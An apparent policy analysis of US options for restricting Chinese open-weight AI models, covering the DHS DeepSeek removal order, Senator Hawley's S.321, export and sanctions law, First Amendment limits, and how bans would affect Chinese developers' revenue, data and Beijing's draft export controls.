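Agencies can publish warnings without special authority, but nobody has to follow them. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* lists the other five as Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The accusation is about copying American models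 and does not show that running a Chinese model is dangerous. The same month, Congress advanced a bill to publicise the risks of Chinese open-source models and promote American ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Warnings can change behaviour without legal force. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* recounts a prediction by Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, that officials would create just enough regulatory risk to make every regulated company back off. He thought they would try not to frighten the big cloud companies, since that would push start-ups to "sketchier" hosts. Just Security lists warning letters from financial regulators among the measures under discussion, and few banks would ignore one.

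Cursor has already told the House committees investigating Chinese models that it would explore phasing the models out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor in August, so Cursor also has a commercial reason to switch.

The Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy have discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage reliance on Chinese models without restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule, and the report mentions no statute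 or penalty. The White House office only advises the president, so another agency or Congress would have to impose the requirement.

How much customers learned from a disclosure rule would depend on its wording. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses Chinese models only through approved American providers. Thomson Reuters, the news agency's owner, said it had "substantially retrained" its Qwen model and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure. A notice that both companies use Chinese AI would be true, but customers might wrongly conclude that their data goes to China.

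The House committees also want disclosure inside the supply chain. Their recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The bill of materials would list the models in a product, and without it most of the stricter measures would be hard to enforce.

### Government systems, contracts and critical infrastructure

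The government has the most power over its own purchases. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a council of agencies investigates a supplier and recommends action. The Director of National Intelligence decides for intelligence systems, the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies and the Secretary of Defense for military systems. An exclusion order stops purchases, and a removal order makes agencies replace what they already have. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the law to a 2017 directive against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky.

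Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin used both powers against DeepSeek in an order that covers the company, its affiliates and third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order is dated 24 July 2026, although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June, and it was not published in the Federal Register until 20 October. Agencies that want an exception must ask Homeland Security in writing within 60 days of the order's issue. CISA then approves or denies each request. Counted from 24 July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order was published. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how the 60 days are counted.

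Most of Mullin's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, including its servers in China, the personal data it collects when users open accounts, and flaws in its iPhone app. These do not apply when an agency runs a copy of the weights on its own machines. The only stated risk that still applies is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The order still bans third-party products built on DeepSeek as well as the app.

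The law firm Wiley explains in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) that standard clauses in civilian contracts require a "reasonable inquiry" into whether the contractor or any subcontractor has supplied DeepSeek products or used them on the job. A contractor that finds any must report them within three business days. The usual penalty for breaking such a clause is losing the contract, which a large contractor may fear more than a fine.

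The order leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). It names no other Chinese developer, so civilian agencies may still use Kimi or Qwen. Reuters reported in September that one federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Some departments and states had already banned DeepSeek, including the Commerce Department, the Navy, New York, Tennessee and Virginia, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. A December 2025 law covers DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

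Two proposals would go beyond DeepSeek. According to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*, the No Adversarial AI Act would keep AI from companies tied to China and other foreign adversaries out of all federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. MeriTalk reports that agencies would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office to use such a system. The other proposal comes from a report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar chair the committees.

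Four of the House report's 12 recommendations would restrict the use of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The federal government would ban every Chinese-developed model from its own systems and from work on federal contracts, remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to pay for them, and extend the existing restrictions beyond DeepSeek. Other recommendations would build up American open models.

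The ban on using Chinese models in contract work could have the widest reach. If a consulting firm wrote software for an agency with a coding tool that runs on a modified copy of Kimi, the ban would apply even though the agency never used the model itself. The firm would have to keep separate tools for federal work or stop using the Chinese model altogether.

Removing Chinese models from critical infrastructure would need more law than the contract ban, because not all power companies and water utilities are federal contractors. Congress or each sector's regulator would have to impose the requirement, define a "sensitive function" and set a penalty. The grant condition would be simpler, since the government could attach it to its own money. The two chairmen cite Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone network equipment, as a reason to act early. A House committee warned about them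 in 2012, but small carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

### Hosts and supply chains

The abandoned order on hosts would have targeted the companies through which most Americans buy access to Chinese models. Read literally, a duty to guarantee security comes close to a ban, because no host can guarantee that any model, Chinese or American, is free of flaws. A duty to pay for losses would be milder, and hosts could include the expected losses in their prices or insure against them. The president would also need a statute authorizing the order, because an executive order alone does not make one private company liable to another.

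Commerce's supply-chain rules rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (discussed in Stanley, 2025). In 2019 Trump used the Act to issue Executive Order 13873, which declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' control of American communications technology. The emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, and the Federal Register's entry for the order (2019) lists a further notice from 11 May 2026. The order lets Commerce forbid transactions that involve technology from a foreign adversary's companies. A rule could bar Americans from buying model access from Moonshot, selling hosted Kimi models, or building Kimi into a product.

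Wilful violations carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, according to OpenJurist's copy of the act. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For example, a host that paid Moonshot $5 million under a forbidden contract would risk a civil penalty of $10 million.

Commerce has used this power against software before. In June 2024 it barred Kaspersky from selling its antivirus program in the United States or updating existing copies there. It did not penalise people who kept using the program, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. GLM-5.2 will work as well in 2028 as it does now, even without updates, so a similar rule for models would leave the copies people already have fully usable.

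### What an Entity List designation would reach

Putting a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List would not legally require Americans to get a licence to download its models, although Axios describes the step as effectively cutting off access without one. The list restricts the supply of controlled items to a named organisation, by export from the United States, re-export from another country or transfer within one. An American who downloads Chinese weights receives a file and supplies nothing to the developer, so there is nothing to license.

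For example, since Commerce listed Z.ai, Amazon has sold access to the company's models, and Commerce's own testers at CAISI have downloaded GLM-5.2. The House committees also point out that anyone can download the weights of Z.ai's models, even though the company, which they call Zhipu, is on the list.

If Moonshot were designated, an American company could not send it controlled chips, unpublished software or technical data without a licence. A host that shared engineering details with Moonshot to make K3 run faster would have to check what it was sending. The revenue-sharing contracts for K3 could continue, because money is not an item under the export rules, though banks and company lawyers might be reluctant. Even without a designation, a company could break the export rules by sending controlled technical files to DeepSeek's API. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese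 AI Models* warns of this kind of risk.

Breaking these rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million criminal fine per violation, according to *Penalties* from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. As of January 2025, the maximum civil penalty was $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar violators from exporting.

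Treasury sanctions would be stronger than an Entity List designation because they can forbid all payments and contracts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. As of mid-October, Commerce had made no Entity List designation over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Reuters reported in late November that officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

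### Senator Hawley's import ban

The strictest bill in Congress is S.321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. Section 3 would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced" in China, starting 180 days after the bill became law. It would forbid exports to China from the same day. The bill's definition of the technology covers anything that "could be used to contribute" to AI capabilities, such as processors, memory, operating systems and cloud services. The import ban could therefore cover Chinese memory chips for AI servers as well as models such as Kimi.

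The penalties in Section 3 come from export law. An individual who wilfully broke the import ban could face 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A civil penalty would not require wilfulness. Its maximum would be about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the maximum for a free download would be about $374,000.

Section 4 would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with Chinese universities and companies, or to transfer research information directly to or from them. Violations would carry no prison term, but fines could reach $100 million for companies and $1 million for individuals. Violators would forfeit federal licences, contracts and grants and lose eligibility for federal financial assistance for five years. The government could also sue for triple damages. For non-citizens, a violation would count as an aggravated felony under immigration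 law, which can lead to deportation. A third prohibition, in section 5, would bar Americans from investing in or lending to certain Chinese AI companies.

S.321 defines "export" but not "importation", so it is unclear whether downloading a Chinese model counts as importing it. A model posted on Hugging Face may already be on an American server, in which case an American who downloads it may not be importing anything. On that reading, the importer is whoever put the file on the server, which could be the Chinese developer. The bill gives the Commerce Secretary 90 days to write regulations, which might settle the question. The bill does not forbid owning or running a Chinese model that is already in the country.

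The American Institute of Physics' science legislation tracker shows no co-sponsors for S.321 and no action after its introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so Hawley would have to reintroduce it as a member of the minority.

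### Legal protection for published information

American export regulations, the emergency powers act and the First Amendment all protect the movement of published information. Each limits different measures, so a restriction that is open to challenge under one may be safe under the others.

The first protection comes from Section 734.7 of the export regulations, which excludes software that its owner has published widely, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog that discusses the June letter to Anthropic. This is a second reason, besides the direction of the transfer, that an Entity List designation would not stop Americans from sharing published weights. Under the same rule, an American company that sent an unmodified GLM-5.2 to its German office would probably not be exporting a controlled item. The exclusion does not cover weights that their owner has kept private.

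The emergency powers act has a broader exemption, and it threatens Commerce's supply-chain rules, Treasury sanctions and any new emergency declaration. ASIL (2021), the American Society of International Law, gives the wording. The president may not use the act to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import of "any information or informational materials", whatever their format or medium. A legal challenge to a rule against Chinese models would need to establish that

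1. the rule rests on the emergency powers act,
2. model weights are informational materials, and
3. the rule regulates their import, at least indirectly.

The text of the rule determines whether the first premise is true. It would be true of Commerce's draft supply-chain rules, but not of the DeepSeek order, which is based on procurement law, or of S.321, because Congress can override its own exemption.

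The second premise is the decisive one. In its favour, the exemption covers every format, and developers publish weights openly as files, usually with a paper explaining how they made them. Against it, people use weights to do work and almost nobody reads them for what they express, so a court could treat them as a digital machine. Peter Harrell's doubts about a ban on using downloaded weights depend on this premise.

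A 2020 TikTok case bears on the third premise. Commerce had tried to ban companies from providing services to the app, and the government argued that the ban covered only business dealings, not users' videos. Judge Wendy Beetlestone found that Commerce lacked the authority because the ban's effect was to stop Americans from exchanging videos. The ruling could matter for Kimi K3 because commercial hosts need a contract with Moonshot. A rule against such contracts would keep the weights off American clouds, and hosts could argue that it indirectly regulated information. The government could answer that the TikTok ruling protected people's own speech, while a ban on a Kimi contract would only stop a sale.

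John Costello, a former Commerce official quoted in CNAS's *Why a broad US TikTok ban is unlikely to take effect soon*, called the exemption "a proxy for the First Amendment" and argued that larger constitutional questions would remain even if the government sidestepped it. Opponents of a ban often cite the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a munition. In *Banning what beats us*, polispandit recalls that a federal court held source code to be protected speech and the government backed down.

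That history is less clear than the blogger suggests. The best-known appeals ruling, in *Bernstein*, lost its force when the court withdrew it for rehearing, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. Another appeals court did hold in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits weights poorly, because no programmer can read 744 billion numbers and understand what their author meant. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all.

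Even if model weights are protected speech, the government can sometimes restrict speech when it has a strong enough reason. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but accepted the law because of the data TikTok collects from Americans. The same reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's own app. It would hardly support a ban on weights that a company runs on its own machines, since no data goes to China. The government would have to justify that ban with evidence of hidden flaws or economic dependence.

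### Three hard cases

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks in *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* how a ban would apply to a Chinese model on an American company's local servers, a Chinese model improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. The table applies each measure to three such cases. For measures without a published text, the entries are inferences from the descriptions above.

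| Measure | A copy downloaded last year | An American model fine-tuned from Chinese weights | A product whose supplier uses a Chinese model unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security advisory | Stays legal | Stays legal | Stays legal |
| Public disclosure | Covered if still in use | Depends on the definition | The company can disclose only what it knows |
| DeepSeek order | Agencies must remove it | Covered if built on DeepSeek | Contractors must ask their subcontractors |
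| Critical infrastructure ban | Operators would have to replace it | Depends on the definition | Covered in principle; hard to spot without a bill of materials |
| Liability for hosts | Untouched on a company's own machines | Depends on the definition | Falls on the supplier's host |
| Supply-chain rules | Covered only if the rule bans continued use | Depends on the definition | Falls mainly on the supplier |
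| Entity List | Untouched | Untouched, unless the maker sends controlled items to the developer | Untouched |
| Import ban (S.321) | Untouched | The base model's import is illegal if it came after the start date | Falls on the supplier that imported the model |

Most of the measures would not apply to copies that have already been downloaded. A ban on future imports or contracts would favour companies that already had copies, and a long notice period, such as the 180 days in S.321, would encourage others to download them before the ban took effect. The US government accepted a similar gap in its December 2025 restrictions on Chinese drones, which applied to new drone models but not to those that farmers and police departments already flew. A ban on continued use would close the gap, but it would have a weaker legal basis because it would forbid people from running files they had obtained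 lawfully.

Definitions matter most for fine-tuned models. S.321 covers technology "developed or produced" in China but sets no threshold for how much American work would change a model's origin. The DeepSeek order covers products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but the scope of that phrase is unclear. It clearly covers a coding assistant fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention method but none of its weights, and a contractor could not easily tell whether the order covers it.

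Only the DeepSeek order already addresses hidden suppliers, because it makes each contractor question its own suppliers, but suppliers can report only what they know. A payroll company may use a customer-support service that routes some messages to Qwen, and neither the payroll company nor its federal customer would see this in the product. Criminal penalties would seldom apply in such cases, because prosecutors would have to prove that someone broke the rule wilfully.

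### How officials would find a breach

Officials could enforce a rule most easily against hosts, which advertise the models they offer, charge for them and keep records. Few companies can host a model as large as K3, so an order to Amazon, Microsoft and Google would remove much of the lawful supply within days. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that once a model is published, export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

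A company that runs a model on its own machines is much harder to catch. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, points out that such use leaves no billing record at OpenRouter or any other seller. An inspector with access to the machines could recognise an unaltered model by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. Uren reports that DoorDash already uses hashes to validate model files. But changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so the test fails on any fine-tuned copy. The inspector could instead compare the weights directly with the published ones, since light fine-tuning would leave a strong resemblance, but this also requires access to the machines.

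Officials would mostly depend on reports to find violations. Employees and competitors could report them, and contractors would have to report their own. The House investigation took seven months of document requests and briefings to learn how three companies used Chinese models, even though those companies answered the committees' questions. Its first finding was that much of the use in the wider economy is hard to track.

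A ban could make the use of Chinese models harder to track. Some use is visible now because of Moonshot's naming rule and because companies such as Airbnb are open about it. Under a ban, disclosure would be an admission of a crime, so a company that kept using a Chinese model would have a strong reason to rename it. Small models would be the easiest to hide because they can run on a single office computer and modified versions are common.

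## Whether an American restriction would slow Chinese developers

The argument that a restriction would slow Chinese developers has three premises:

1. American use of Chinese models gives their developers money, data or influence.
2. A restriction would cut that off.
3. Without it, the developers' next models would come later or be worse.

All three conditions have to hold for the same benefit. For example, Americans might pay Chinese developers too little to affect training, or supply valuable data through a route that the restriction leaves open. Security concerns could separately justify a restriction even if it did not slow Chinese developers.

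### Who gets paid

A Chinese developer receives all the revenue from tokens sold through its own API and pays for the computers that serve them. It usually receives nothing from American hosts or from companies that run the weights themselves, except under contracts like the one Moonshot requires for Kimi K3. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China see such terms as the start of a "monetization phase", in which developers that won users with free weights begin to charge for them.

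MiniMax and Z.ai both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they publish accounts. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million, of which 60.8%, or $70.8 million, came from outside mainland China. MiniMax doesn't separate American customers from other foreign ones, so Americans paid at most $70.8 million. The foreign share fell from 71.8% a year earlier because sales in mainland China grew more than fivefold while foreign sales roughly tripled.

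Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan (about $142 million), five times the figure for the first half of 2025. Its own platform and API brought in 86.5% of that revenue. Z.ai grew this fast while on the Entity List, but its growth is weak evidence about the effect of a ban because the listing never stopped Americans from buying from the company.

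MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development in the half-year, and Z.ai spent about $317 million. Each spent more than twice its revenue.

These accounts give a rough upper limit on how much an American ban could reduce MiniMax's research spending. In the extreme case, where all its foreign customers were American and a ban removed them, MiniMax would lose $70.8 million in revenue but would also stop paying for the computers that served them. It keeps about 18 cents of each dollar after such costs, so it would have about $13 million less to spend, equal to 4% of its research budget. If a third of its foreign customers were American, the loss would equal 1.4% of that budget. Foreign sales may be more profitable than Chinese ones, since Luong notes that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. But even if foreign customers supplied all of MiniMax's $20.8 million gross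 profit, losing them would cost it the equivalent of 7% of its research budget.

### A host ban and an API ban compared

The cost to a developer also depends on whether Washington blocks the developer's own API or American companies that host its model. Suppose American customers spend $20 million a year on one Chinese model, half through the developer's API and half through American hosts, at the same prices. Suppose also that the developer keeps 25% of its API sales after running costs, close to the 24.6% margin Z.ai reports for its API business.

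Hosts pay the developer nothing under a free licence and 30% of their revenue under a K3-style contract. That share is the most that Moonshot was reportedly asking for in August. Almost all of it would be gross profit for the developer, because the host runs the computers. The table shows how the developer's yearly revenue and gross profit would change.

| What Washington bans | What the customers do | Free licence | K3-style contract |
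|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts only | Stop using the model | No change | Revenue −$3m, profit −$3m |
| Hosts only | Move to the developer's API | Revenue +$10m, profit +$2.5m | Revenue +$7m, profit −$0.5m |
| The API only | Stop using the model | Revenue −$10m, profit −$2.5m | Revenue −$10m, profit −$2.5m |
| The API only | Move to American hosts | Revenue −$10m, profit −$2.5m | Revenue −$7m, profit +$0.5m |
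| Both | Stop using the model | Revenue −$10m, profit −$2.5m | Revenue −$13m, profit −$5.5m |

With these figures, a developer with a K3-style contract makes more profit on each dollar customers spend at a host (30 cents) than at its own API (25 cents). An API ban that sent customers to American hosts could therefore leave Moonshot slightly better off. If Moonshot settled for a share below 25%, it would be slightly worse off.

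A ban on hosts alone has a worse side effect, since it could push customers to the developer's own service, where their data may go to China. Only a ban on both the hosts and the developer's service reliably cuts the developer's income. Extending the ban to copies that companies run themselves would reduce that income little further, because most of those copies earn the developer nothing.

### Whether lost sales would delay the next model

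Investors, rather than customers, currently pay for most of the training. MiniMax reports that it met its cash needs in the first half of 2026 mainly from financing. On 14 and 16 July it completed sales of new shares and of bonds due in 2027, raising about HK$15.9 billion (roughly $2 billion) after costs. That is nearly 30 times what all its foreign customers paid in the previous six months.

A ban could still hurt Chinese developers by lowering what investors will pay for their shares. Investors may be valuing these companies on their access to a world market, and would pay less if the richest part of it closed. Luong credits popular open models with helping new Chinese companies raise capital, and MiniMax's share price doubled on its first day of trading. Nobody has measured how far an American ban would lower share prices. If a ban delayed any Chinese model, it would probably do so by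 making new shares harder to sell.

Chinese developers are also short of compute, which makes losing customers less costly. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups for K3 because it couldn't serve everyone. A developer with a queue like that can give an American customer's place to someone else or use the chips for training. Z.ai reports that its average API price roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and late August, while the number of tokens its platform processed rose more than 40-fold. A company in that position could replace many of its lost American sales.

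The Chinese government would probably make up part of any remaining loss. Its support for open AI dates to a 2017 national plan, and the August 2025 AI+ Initiative made widespread adoption the main goal of AI policy. Luong explains that China, which started late and was short of compute, wanted as many people as possible to use AI without depending on foreign proprietary technology.

Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered cloud companies up to half off their electricity bills, and the government also subsidises customers' use of models through APIs. The House committees also cite state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute as forms of support. But data centres in the three provinces were running at only 20 to 30% of capacity in mid-2025, which suggests that cheap power did not solve their problems.

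The best argument for acting early is that sales are growing much faster than research costs. Z.ai's revenue grew fivefold in a year while its research spending rose by a third. If both kept that pace for another year, revenue in the first half of 2027 would be about 4.8 billion yuan and research spending about 2.8 billion. Customers would then be paying for a substantial share of the training, and losing American customers would hurt more. Few companies grow fivefold twice in a row, so this is an upper estimate.

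### What developers learn from other people's use

When other people run copies of a developer's model, the developer learns only what they choose to publish, such as bug reports, test scores and modified versions. If an American hospital runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines, for example, Z.ai doesn't learn what the staff asked or whether the answers were good. AWS also promises not to pass customers' data to the developers of the models it hosts.

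Developers learn much more from their own services. Z.ai collects records of the steps a model takes through a long task, which it calls long-horizon agent trajectories. It gathers some of them through its "developer ecosystem", filters them and uses them to train the next model. Z.ai told investors that wide distribution through open-source releases is "a prerequisite" for getting feedback on real tasks. This is probably because free weights make a model familiar, and some of the people who try it then become paying users. By late August, Z.ai's platform had more than 7.4 million users.

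Z.ai also tests models on other companies' platforms. Before it released GLM-5.3-Flash in August, it put the model on OpenRouter and OpenCode, a coding tool, under the name Ox-Alpha, without identifying itself as the maker. Within a week Ox-Alpha was the most-used model on both, and it handled more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Z.ai describes this as testing with real requests and gives no breakdown by country. A ban on Chinese models would have made such a trial illegal in the United States, but the ban would have been difficult to enforce because users didn't know who had made the model.

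Post-training on long tasks can improve a model considerably. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and number of weights as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai reports that over one month it changed only the amount of post-training. The share of tasks the model completed rose by more than 50% on a coding test that Z.ai chose and ran itself, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

However, much of this training material doesn't come from customers. Z.ai uses AI agents to turn patterns from real work into practice tasks, and other agents to check that the tasks can be solved. It also has one model write solutions while another reviews and tests them. An API ban would cut off the material that comes from American users, but a ban on American hosts would not. Chinese developers could partly replace that material with data from users elsewhere and with machine-made tasks.

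Luong expects data from Chinese industry to matter more in the long run. Small models that companies adapt for factories, warehouses and robots produce records that are not on the internet and that help improve the next version. At one factory in Guangdong, AI trained on camera data cut the rate of equipment repairs by 20%. An American restriction would not affect this data. But Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was fragmented and had become a leading bottleneck.

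### What outside engineers add

Outside engineers write software that makes a popular model faster, cheaper or easier to use, and the model's developer can benefit without paying them. Z.ai, for example, used SGLang, an open-source program for running large models, as the base for the software that serves GLM-5.3-Flash. It then adapted that software to Chinese chips and reports that performance on the same hardware tripled.

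Companies also adapt open models for specialised uses that the original developer would never have time for. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had fine-tuned from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. By then, developers were uploading nearly twice as many modified versions of Chinese models as of American ones.

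A restriction would stop only part of this. Engineers publish most of the work openly, so Chinese companies could keep reading American code even if Americans couldn't use Chinese models. Some of the most useful adaptation also takes place inside China, as with ByteDance's model. But American engineers might stop writing software for Kimi or GLM if their employers could no longer use those models, and the research ban in section 4 of S.321 would forbid direct work with Chinese companies. Chinese developers would lose some free help, though it is hard to estimate how much.

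### Markets outside the United States

An American ban would leave most of the world's customers free to buy Chinese models. MiniMax has users in more than 230 countries and regions. Total downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face overtook those of American models in August 2025, and seven of the ten most downloaded models that November and December were Chinese. Downloads are a crude measure, since they include downloads by Americans and are weak evidence of how much people use a model afterwards.

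Companies in India choose among open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Price is a large part of the appeal. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, averaged across input and output prices, and the two models had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. An American ban would not change that comparison for buyers in India or Brazil.

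Some argue that a ban would leave foreign markets to China. American companies would lose experience with models their foreign competitors use, and American hosts might also have to stop selling them abroad. A Commerce Department supply-chain rule could apply to everyone under American jurisdiction, and so to Amazon's data centres in Asia. Customers there would then look for another host. Luong warns that the United States could lose both the global user base and the ability to set technical standards, even while its best models stay ahead.

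The House chairmen reply that dependence at home is the larger danger. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment and Chinese drones, but argue that models are harder to deal with because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and replacing it can take months. They also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy, who described the strategy as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

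The comparison with Huawei fits future models better than existing ones. A telephone company needs Huawei's parts and updates, whereas a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 keeps working without Z.ai. However, American companies can't be sure of getting GLM-6, or of getting it on the same terms. This dependence is a reason for Americans to limit their use of Chinese models, but it doesn't show that a ban would slow Chinese developers. The US government could reduce the dependence by restricting Chinese models in sensitive systems at home, while leaving American hosts free to sell them abroad.

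### Beijing's draft export controls

The House committees also warn that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries took a step in that direction with Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and 17 would require a licence.

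The proposal that matters most for open-weight models would require a licence to export the core technology of certain large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that a model needs to meet only one of three tests:

| Test | Threshold | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least 10²⁶ operations | None by 20 October; the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
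| Size | At least 2 trillion weights | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Ranking | Among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, number of calls, safety or training efficiency | Unclear; the draft names no ranking body |

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the same three thresholds. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combines the size test with a different requirement, for models trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Both law firms treat the two as separate, so on their reading a model with 2 trillion weights would need a licence regardless of its training data.

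The ranking test could cover models far below the size threshold, such as GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion weights. One measure in the draft is the number of calls a model receives, and GLM-5.3-Flash reached first place on OpenRouter on its first day. Chinese officials would decide whether that counts as a top-ten place.

How a model reaches foreign users also affects whether its developer needs a licence. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson set out the distinctions in an account for the state news agency Xinhua by 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

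- Selling access to a covered model through an API, an app or a website is not a technology export and needs no licence.
- Installing a covered model on computers abroad is an export and needs one. If the Chinese company owns the cloud it uses there, it can get the licence automatically.
- Publishing a covered model's weights also qualifies for an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as clearance more or less on filing.
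- Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, falls outside the controls.

Under these rules, Moonshot could most easily sell a future Kimi model from its own servers. Selling it through Amazon would be harder unless Moonshot had already published the weights. The draft therefore leaves open the route that raises the most serious data concerns for Americans.

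It is also unclear whether a licence like K3's, which involves contracts with hosts, counts as open source. Officials could decide that the public download is enough to qualify, or they could treat each contract with a foreign host as a separate export.

Officials and analysts explain the controls differently. The ministry says it wants to keep AI "under human control" and stop attackers from using it against critical systems. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* repeats the ministry's assurance that it will encourage open-source development. In *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia sees the controls as a response to Western governments' own requirements on key technologies. ChinaTalk notes that Beijing has recently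 used the catalogue for technologies China dominates, such as rare-earth processing, which gives it leverage over other countries.

### What is already in force

From the day Announcement 48 was published until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports they had begun but not finished. This covers selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives licensing model weights as an example. The firm also stresses that registration is not a licence, and that the promised easier terms are not yet law.

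ChinaTalk reports that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a duty, and infers that Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license. The rule on foreign ownership also covers cases like Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal.

On 22 October a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their models for open release and licensing abroad, as ChinaTechNews reported in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). That was six days after the duty to register began, so registration can be quick. But both companies are prominent and the announcement was meant to reassure people, so a small developer might wait longer. No DeepSeek model has 2 trillion weights, so the company either expected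 the ranking test to cover it or registered as a precaution.

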